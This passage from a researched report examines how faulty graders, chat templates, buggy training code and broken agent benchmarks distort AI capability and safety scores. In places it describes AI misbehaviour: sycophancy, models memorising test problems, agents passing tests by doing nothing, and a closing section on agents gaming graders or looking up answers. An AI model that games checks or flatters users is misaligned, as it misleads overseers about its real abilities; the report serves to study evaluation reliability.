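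The model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. The rate was 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu and 10.6% for Mandarin Chinese. For Korean, French and Farsi, it was between 6.7% and 8.9%.

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The model grader often accepted these replies, so its typical mistake produced false assurance. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The reply explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The model grader rated this acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader thought the level of detail endorsed the plan. Some readers would agree with the model's rating, so not every disagreement is a clear grading error.

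A disagreement rate does not show how far off the safety score is, because lenient and strict errors cancel out in the total. On the Japanese replies, the model grader would overstate the acceptance rate by 18.9 points if every disagreement came from leniency, but the rate would be exactly right if both kinds of error were equally common, even with nearly a fifth of the labels wrong. Both kinds did occur. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that the model grader accepted encouragement of a harmful idea as long as the reply gave no detailed steps. The grader also treated some deliberately public information as private.

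These error rates are large compared with the differences between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Based on the human labels, both models' acceptance rates in other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English rates. If only the model grader had been used, grading errors alone could have produced a difference of that size between English and Japanese. Vij and colleagues avoided this by using the human verdict wherever it differed from the model grader's.

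The human labels also have weaknesses. Most languages had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again. The right answer could also depend on where the annotator lived. One prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up exercise on models that act with tools, used two model graders instead of one. Two features of the design could make the graders look better than they are. The human annotators could consult the graders' verdicts, which may have drawn them toward agreement. The disagreement rate also leaves out tasks that the annotators considered impossible to assess, a category the graders could not choose.

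A model grader can be consistent without being accurate. When Gringras had Gemini regrade 10,870 replies from the refusal test, Gemini gave the same verdict as before 98.3% of the time. A different model, GPT-5.2, then graded a sample of about 50 replies from each of the four tests. On the same scale as before, its agreement with the original scores was 0.93 for BBQ and 0.95 for TruthfulQA, where a parser had compared letters with an answer key. Agreement was only 0.49 on the refusal test, which Gemini had graded. The samples are small, but this gap is what one would expect if two capable models apply different standards for what counts as a refusal.

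### Limits and corrections of the 2026 study

Gringras worked alone, built the study's software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, and then tested that model along with five others. Small decisions about prompt layout or answer patterns could therefore favor replies written in Opus's style. When Gringras left Opus out of the analysis, the loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant. The much smaller effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. Leaving Opus out does not remove the influence it may have had on the parser that read the other models' replies. Removing that influence would require repeating the study with independently written software.

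The study also contained errors of its own. All 2,000 sycophancy records labeled Gemini 3 Pro came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original post ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of the six models and said it gave independent answers to only 6.0% of the questions asked directly. The post also reported that all three scaffolds reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The revision excludes the mislabeled records and reports improvements of 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1 points. Only the 2.1-point improvement, from a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, is statistically significant.

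An even larger correction concerned the effect of answer format. Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without lettered options. The first version reported that models were safe on 83.0% of BBQ questions with options and 99.2% without them, a gap of 16.2 points. The revision raised the figure with options to 94.3% and left the other unchanged, which reduced the gap to 4.8 points. The gap for sycophancy stayed the same, at 33.7% with options and 53.3% without.

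Even the remaining gaps are hard to interpret, because a parser scored the lettered answers and a language model graded the open ones. A lenient grader would have created a gap without any change in behavior. The post argued against this explanation because MMLU scores moved the other way, from 85.4% with options to 76.2% without, which general leniency would not produce. But the grader had separate instructions for each test and could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU, as the revised paper acknowledges. Gringras had a language model audit 30 of the open BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts. The paper says that blinded regrading by people would be a stronger check.

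## Wrong chat templates and understated baselines

The parsers and graders in the previous section misread a model's replies. A wrong chat template makes the replies themselves worse by changing the text the model receives, so even a perfect grader will produce a misleading score.

### One message in four forms

Software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as "user" or "assistant". The model reads a single stream of tokens, so the template has to convert the list into text, and developers have written templates that do this in incompatible ways. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023) shows three formats in use at the time. One puts a plain name and a colon before each message, another encloses each message in tags for its role, and a third combines special boundary markers with role names in ordinary text.

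Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg?"

| Case | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Correct template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| No template | The question alone |
| Another model's template | The word "User" and a colon, the question, the word "Bot" and a colon |
| Last marker missing | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn |

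The reply degrades because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face explains in its current manual, and this remains true after conversational training. That training teaches the model that a helpful answer follows the marker for the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model could just as well follow a question about eggs with a second question, as a web page might. If the software uses another model's template, the text still looks like a conversation, so the model may answer, but its training did not cover that format. If only the last marker is missing, the model may write another message as the user. Raschka, in *why prompt templates matter*, describes the reverse mistake, in which the software adds a marker for a new assistant turn after the assistant has finished.

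None of these mistakes produces an error message. Until 2023, Hugging Face's library stored one chat format per model family, so every version of LLaMA got the same format regardless of how its developers had trained it. The library now stores a template with each model.

Base models, which are trained to continue text but not to hold conversations, are a harder case because they may have no correct template. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several of them 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each reply answered the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had included questions paired with answers in the models' initial training text. A template can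 therefore raise one base model's score and lower another's.

### The delimiter before the answer

Even a correct template can cause errors when used with the harness. lm-evaluation-harness joins a question to its answer with a delimiter, normally a space, so that "Answer:" is followed by " blue". According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, turning on the template option removes this space because the template already controls the spacing after the assistant's marker.

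This can affect a user who pastes the markers into the question by hand and leaves the option off. The prompt looks right, but the harness still inserts its default space and looks up the probability of " blue", when the model was trained to produce "blue" without the space. These are different tokens, as with the answer letters in MMLU.

The option also changes the solved examples, which the harness presents by default as earlier turns of the conversation, with the user asking and the assistant answering. Two runs that differ only in this setting therefore differ in their markers, spacing and example layout, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone which change mattered.

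Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard once mixed runs that used the chat template with runs that didn't. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, a user named Etherll complained that a model's scores had dropped sharply after a new run with the template. Hugging Face's staff replied that the template matched the model's intended use, and that the leaderboard kept only the latest run, with or without the template. Models ranked next to each other could therefore have been tested in different formats.

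### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

When an understated score is used as a baseline, it also makes whatever researchers compare with it look better than it is. This problem was the subject of a dispute in 2025 over reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts at a task and makes highly scored behavior more likely. In mathematics, a program can score attempts by checking the final answer. Several papers reported large gains from this training with very little guidance, such as a single training problem or a reward for the model's own confidence.

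In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. The model scored about 49% before this training. Its score rose by 28.8 points when they rewarded correct answers, by 24.6 points when they rewarded wrong answers, and by 21.4 points when they assigned rewards at random.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in 2025 and argued that most had understated their starting models' scores. They compared the reported scores with Alibaba's or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which re-evaluated many models under one setup. The re-evaluation gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 64.3% on MATH-500. If the trained models' scores stay as reported, the gain from random rewards falls from 21 points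 to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 29 to about 14. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in Alibaba's tests or the re-evaluation.

Chandak and colleagues suspected wrong prompt formats, poor answer extraction, short output limits and unsuitable sampling temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next token. They had to use the settings described in each paper to guess which of these problems applied. Some of the official figures also came from prompts with solved examples, which the papers had not used. They concede that this comparison is not fully fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

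A reader who checked the figures raised the stronger objection that nobody had run the trained and untrained models through the same improved setup. A better setup might add 15 points to both, which would leave the reported gains unchanged. The reader also found 49% believable, since Alibaba's own paper reported only 55.4% for the base model.

Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% referred to the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other training projects had measured 64.8% and 63.6% on the subset. They agreed that it would be better to run every evaluation under one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models were not public. The reader concluded that the papers had given too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false. The critique on its own seems to support that weaker conclusion.

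### How far the baseline moves

Other measurements help explain the gap. Liu and colleagues tested the same model under several prompt formats, as did Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Both groups' scores come from runs without random sampling, except for the averages in parentheses.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's template for its R1-Zero model | 0.0 | Liu and colleagues |
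| Qwen chat template | 50.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen chat template | 50.6 (average of 16 samples: 48.8) | Wu and colleagues |
| Four solved examples | 61.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Standardized setup | 64.3 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| No template | 69.0 | Liu and colleagues |
| No template | 72.2 (average of 16 samples: 68.5) | Wu and colleagues |

The disputed 49% is close to the scores with the chat template, so the template probably accounts for most of the gap. The base model had not learned the template's format. The template suits the conversational version, which scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without it in tests by Wu and colleagues. This small gain also weakens the idea that a better setup would raise every model's score equally. A model that has learned the template during reinforcement learning might gain equally little.

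Wu and colleagues therefore attribute much of the apparent improvement to the model adapting to the template. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen did this for none of the problems in a test published after its release. Correcting the prompt makes the comparison on MATH-500 fairer, but the score still reflects memorization as well as mathematical skill.

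To separate the two, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Training with correct rewards raised the model's performance above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. So the model did learn something from reinforcement learning with correct rewards, and the surprising gains from random rewards depended on the older test.

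The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* accepts that the model is extremely sensitive to its prompt. Putting meaningless filler text around the question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. The team maintains that its results hold across several prompts, and it never presented random rewards as a way to teach mathematics. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a bias in the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has. On that reading, the critics and the team agree that the model had much of the ability before training, but they disagree about whether the gain should have been measured from a 49% baseline.

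### A re-evaluation under one setup

*A Sober Look* contains the kind of comparison the reader had asked for, though mostly for other training projects. Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a model's score varies between runs. They ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices during sampling. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 points, and scores varied most on two short competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

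Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. When they compared two harnesses with the other settings fixed, one model scored 26.6% in both, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other.

They then tested published models with the same harness and type of GPU, tuning the sampling settings for each model and using a template that suited it. AIME and AMC scores are averaged over ten runs, and MATH-500 scores over three. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's own chat version.

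| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Conversational version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Even with a better setup, reinforcement learning raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 15 points. *Spurious Rewards* reported about twice that gain for correct rewards, although the training recipes differ. The improvements on AIME 2024 hardly carried over to the 2025 problems, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to familiar tests.

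Models that started from a stronger base gained less. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. In the re-evaluation, the three Open-RS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the models made from this base, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests.

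### Errors in two training libraries

In these cases, the test undervalued a sound starting model. Software errors can also weaken a baseline during training, so that it scores low even on a perfect evaluation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in research on combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

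The standard training recipe is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. "Mixed-policy" methods combine the two in a single stage, and several papers had reported that this worked better. Limozin and colleagues found that the apparent advantage came largely from weak SFT baselines, and that two bugs caused most of that weakness.

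The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. For each batch of examples, training software calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change the model. When a batch does not fit into memory, the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can move the optimizer, the part that carries out the update, from the graphics processor to the main processor. When it did, the code copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer. It added up the later gradients correctly on the graphics processor but never copied the total to the optimizer. With eight micro-batches, for example, each update would have used an eighth of the data. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected other programs built on it.

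The smaller bug, in a library called OpenRLHF, concerned averaging. SFT should minimize the average error over all tokens in the worked solutions:

correct loss = total error of all tokens / total number of tokens

OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The correct loss is 1.9, but OpenRLHF's method gives 1.5 because each token in the first batch counts nine times as much as one in the second. The method came from the first stage of training, where batches contain equal numbers of tokens, so both calculations give the same result.

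Limozin and colleagues measured each bug's effect by running SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the repairs. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general test.

| SFT software | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate training library | 53.8 |

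The close match with verl is good evidence that the repairs were complete. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines and distorted the comparison.

With correct software, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, against 53.2% for SRFT, the best mixed-policy method. A shortened version with a tenth of the reinforcement-learning steps reached 55.6%. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT scored higher than the standard recipe, 62.5% to 59.9%. SRFT's own baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. This was a poor setting rather than a bug, but correcting it reduced SRFT's lead over plain SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

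The difference was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, where the corrected recipe scored 43.7% and the best mixed-policy method 21.5%. That comparison is less controlled, because the 21.5% came from the method's own paper, which had used a simpler chat template. Earlier researchers had chosen the simpler template because Llama seemed unable to follow the full one. After correct SFT, Llama followed the full template without difficulty, so the faulty training probably caused the apparent limitation. Two mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues reran scored 14.4% and 15.6%, which suggests that the template does not explain most of the difference.

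One paper had not released its exact training configuration and another had not described its SFT settings, so Limozin and colleagues assumed that both had inherited the faulty baseline. A mixed-policy stage might still help after correct SFT, since none of the papers had tried that. Qwen had apparently memorized parts of MATH-500, one of the six tests, but both sides of the comparison used the same base model, and the pattern was stronger for Llama.

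The same bugs could produce false assurance in a safety evaluation. Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model on a dangerous task to estimate how capable a determined user could make it. If the software silently discards most of the training data, the model learns less than it could, and the estimate is too low.

### Refusal rates under different templates

Safety training also uses a particular conversation format, and there is direct evidence that refusals depend on it. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tested Meta's 2023 conversational model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

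The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that were harmful, for the original model and for a copy that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on school mathematics. They trained the copy with the chat markers but without a safety prompt (an instruction to answer safely).

| Format during the test | Original model (%) | Fine-tuned copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no chat markers | 11.75 | 34.08 |
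| Alpaca instruction format, no chat markers | 16.25 | 33.50 |
| Chat markers | 2.75 | 11.00 |
| Chat markers around the Alpaca format | 4.75 | 20.50 |
| Chat markers and a safety prompt | 0.00 | 1.08 |

Leaving out the chat markers multiplied the original model's rate of harmful replies by about 4.3 for plain requests and by about 3.4 for requests in the Alpaca format, a wording that researchers had made popular for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy's measured rate ranged from about 1% to 34% with no change to the model.

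On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the original model gave at most one harmful reply under any of the five formats. An evaluator who used only AdvBench would have wrongly concluded that the template did not matter.

Whether a wrong template causes a false alarm or false assurance depends on how people will use the model. If a company always applies the chat markers, a test without them gives a false alarm, measuring a rate of 11.75% or more when the product's rate is 2.75%. If the test includes the safety prompt and the product does not, the result is false assurance. For the fine-tuned copy, such a test would give a rate of about 1% when the true rate was 11%. The developer of an open model cannot ensure that people use the format it tested, because anyone who runs the model can choose another.

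A missing template could also make a model look safer than it is. The model may continue the request instead of answering it, and the grader may count the result as a refusal, as can happen with garbled replies. Lyu's results show the opposite effect, but they come from a small model from 2023, and other models may behave differently.

The opening words of a reply also affect how safe a model appears, and some harnesses let the evaluator supply them. For example, lm-evaluation-harness has a setting that places text directly after the marker for the assistant's turn. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety-trained models often begin their refusals with stock phrases such as "I cannot". It also reports that base models, which have had no safety training, produced fewer harmful replies when given a refusal phrase as the start of their reply.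 If a harness supplied such an opening, the evaluation would overstate how cautious the model is without it.

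## Agent benchmarks that failed correct solutions

Most of the errors described so far distorted a single reply or caused it to be misgraded. Agent benchmarks grade the outcome of many steps, and a capable agent may reach a valid outcome that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. The grader can then reject good work even if the prompt, template and parser have no errors.

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that measures whether agents can reproduce published research, failed correct solutions. In each of the 45 tasks on its hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code, data and README file of a paper from computer science, social science or medicine. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results, such as which group in a plot has the highest median.

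### From 42% to 95%

In late 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that compares models under the same conditions, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 42% of the tasks in CORE-Bench using HAL's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the model's developer, ran it in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and got 78%. Carlini also found that the grader had rejected correct answers. The HAL team checked these findings for three days, then announced a corrected score of 95% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

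HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, confirms all three figures. The task counts below follow from the percentages.

| Scaffold and grading | Score (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42.2 | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8 | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, corrected by hand | 95.5 | 42 of 44 |

The change of scaffold therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise and the corrected grading for about 18. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* does not give this split and describes the grading faults first, so a reader could easily attribute most of the gain to correcting them.

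The published counts don't quite match. The HAL team accepted eight answers after checking them by hand and deleted one task, which should have produced 43 successes, so either one of the eight or the deleted task must already have counted as a success. It is also unclear exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the grading, because HAL published no hand-corrected score for the CORE-Agent run. If some of that run's 26 failures were also correct answers, the scaffold accounted for less than 36 points of the gain.

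With Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 44% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 51% to 42%. The HAL team could not explain the difference. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, hindered stronger ones.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Many CORE-Bench answers are numbers, and some papers' code gives slightly different results each time. The designers therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, give code for this calculation, which amounts to

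accepted range = mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *s* is the standard deviation of their results, and *t* is a statistical constant, about 4.30 for three runs. If the runs give 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the grader accepts anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But if all three runs give the same number, *s* is zero and the grader accepts only that number. The accepted range was therefore narrowest for the papers whose code was most reproducible. In Anthropic's example, the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

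Other rejections came from questions with more than one defensible answer. One required a p-value, but the paper's code produced three. Another required the color of the highest line, but two plots showed the same quantity in different colors. In a third, a group had one name in the figure and a different name in the data, and the grader accepted only one. One agent answered a true-or-false question with the programming value for "true" instead of the word, and the software treated the two as different. Answer keys could also be wrong. One listed the lowest value on an axis when the task was to give the highest.

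The deleted task was impossible for another reason. Its code had to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

### Why strong agents expose these errors

When CORE-Bench was new, the best agents solved about 20% of its tasks. According to Nadgir and colleagues, those agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions, so they seldom produced a correct answer for the grader to reject.

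When a grader rejects correct solutions, strong agents lose more points than weak ones, and the fault is easier to notice in their results. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the grader rejects a fifth of all correct solutions. An agent that solves 20 tasks gets credit for 16, and only 4 of its 84 recorded failures are grading errors. Someone who reads ten of those failures will more likely than not find no grading errors. An agent that solves 95 tasks gets credit for 76, and 19 of its 24 recorded failures are grading errors, so almost any sample of them would include one.

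Faulty grading in CORE-Bench also hid that an agent had passed a threshold. The designers had kept a second set of papers private and planned to start using it once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 scored 78% under the original grading and far above 80% after the correction.

Nothing dangerous depended on that trigger, but developers use similar thresholds to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability is also less likely to get the scrutiny CORE-Bench got. Carlini works for the company whose model had lost points, so he had a motive to look for the missing ones. A developer has no such motive when its model scores low on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

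The hardest tasks matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities, but their results are also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. A safe model would also fail every attempt. To tell a broken task from a safe model, evaluators need at least a known solution that the grader accepts.

### The corrected version of CORE-Bench

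The December correction concerned correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Nadgir and colleagues later searched agents' logs, by hand and with language models, for errors in both directions. They found 15 tasks with errors: seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer key. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without reproducing the paper. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the original 45 were defective.

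Some shortcuts were simple. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, and an agent could guess it because the plotting software assigns colors in a fixed order. Another asked how many counter-arguments of a certain kind appeared in a dataset, which an agent could find by counting rows in a file that came with the paper.

Even careful checking missed a few faults. For one task, three trial runs had given the same answer. After several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run.

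CORE-Bench v1.1 drops 16 old tasks, repairs 15 and adds 10 new ones, for a total of 39. Its grader accepts unrounded numbers and tiny differences in value. Scores remained high. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in one scaffold, and several versions of OpenAI's models reached 97.4%. This suggests that the shortcuts were not the main reason for leading agents' high scores.

The gap between scaffolds was much smaller for Opus 4.5 on v1.1 than on the original test. The model solved 35 of 39 tasks in Claude Code and 32 in CORE-Agent, a gap of 8 percentage points, down from 36. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks had changed and CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task, while Claude Code had 45 minutes. The choice of scaffold still mattered greatly for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The version of a scaffold could matter too, since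 GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

CORE-Bench was a small project, but widely used benchmarks had similar faults. The May 2026 release note for Terminal-Bench 2.1 listed fixes to 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Others gave agents too little memory or time, or had instructions that did not match their tests. One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests expected the output of another system, Spark SQL.

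Buchanan and colleagues, who led the repair, found mismatches between instructions and tests in 16 of the 28 tasks, outside changes in 12 and resource problems in 8. Some tasks had more than one fault. Before releasing version 2.0, its developers had reviewed it by hand, checked it with language models and tried to cheat its tests, so these faults remained after more checking than most benchmarks get.

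The largest gains came from five tasks where the tests had often rejected valid solutions. Averaged over all agents, success on each rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. On one, which requires a program that works in two languages, it rose from 5% to 80%. Fixing a typesetting task instead lowered its success rate, from 53% to 37%. A broken setup had left the grading code without a reference answer, so it had accepted outputs that it should have rejected.

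The ranking of 19 combinations of model and scaffold hardly changed after the repairs, with no agent moving more than three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped only agents that could solve hard tasks. A customer choosing between two models could mostly have relied on the old ranking, but anyone comparing a strong model's score with a fixed threshold could have underestimated it by 12 points.

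Z.ai, a Chinese developer that had published its own corrected version earlier, usually fixed mismatches between the instructions and the test by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because stating what the test checks for can give away part of the answer.

On the repaired version, more than half of the failed attempts ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. The gap nearly closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, so it came mostly from Terminus-2 being slower. A time limit is legitimate in a test of efficiency, but in a test of dangerous capability it produces false assurance if an attacker could let the agent keep working.

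To check whether other benchmarks had such defects, Buchanan and colleagues examined 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. Their automated review flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 were defective. The reviewers also found two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks. One made the grader run the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench itself fixed another 19 tasks and removed eight.

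### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, is more directly connected to safety decisions. An agent receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. It has to repair the bug without seeing the tests used to grade its repair. Those tests come from the project's own fix, so they may check details that the bug report does not mention.

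OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI found that the benchmark systematically underestimated models' abilities. One task required the agent to word a warning exactly as the project's developers had agreed in a discussion the agent could not see.

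OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any one of its three reviewers found a serious fault, which probably removed some sound problems too. It assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining problems. GPT-4o with the best available scaffold scored 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. Easier problems explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

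This review missed some faults. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention. An agent that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed before the tests ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the task description did not mention. For example, one project had fixed three bugs together. The task description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

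The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, so it overstates the error rate of the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to 6 points in six months. That slowdown could have been largely due to faulty problems rather than the limits of the models.

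GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though not necessarily through better programming. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software included this parameter, apparently because it had seen the release notes during training. The tests could therefore reject a correct repair by a model that had never seen the project's fix and accept one by a model that had seen it in training.

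OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. Less than five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation after concluding that almost 30% of the new benchmark was broken too, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports.

### Credit for doing nothing

A grader can also pass an agent that has not done the task. In TauBench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should recognize this and decline, leaving the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so it can pass too.

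Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that gave only empty replies. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. In the formula for marking errors, the empty-reply agent's true success rate *p* is zero, so its observed score equals *w*, the share of failures that the grader marks as successes. A working agent may have a different *w*, because it might make forbidden changes.

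Whether this is false safety assurance depends on how the score is used. An airline checking whether an agent obeys its rules could mistake a crashed agent for an obedient one. An investor judging whether agents can replace customer service staff would overestimate their ability, which is more a commercial error than a safety one.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements. On SWE-Lancer, which tests freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 points because its random test inputs missed many errors.

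The most relevant case for safety was CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist of common faults to it and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points. An inflated score on a test of hacking ability is a false alarm that could lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily or prepare for the wrong threats.

### Looking up the answer

Agents can also pass a sound test without doing the intended work. NIST divides such cheating into gaming the grader, as in the crashed-server case, and finding information that gives away the solution.

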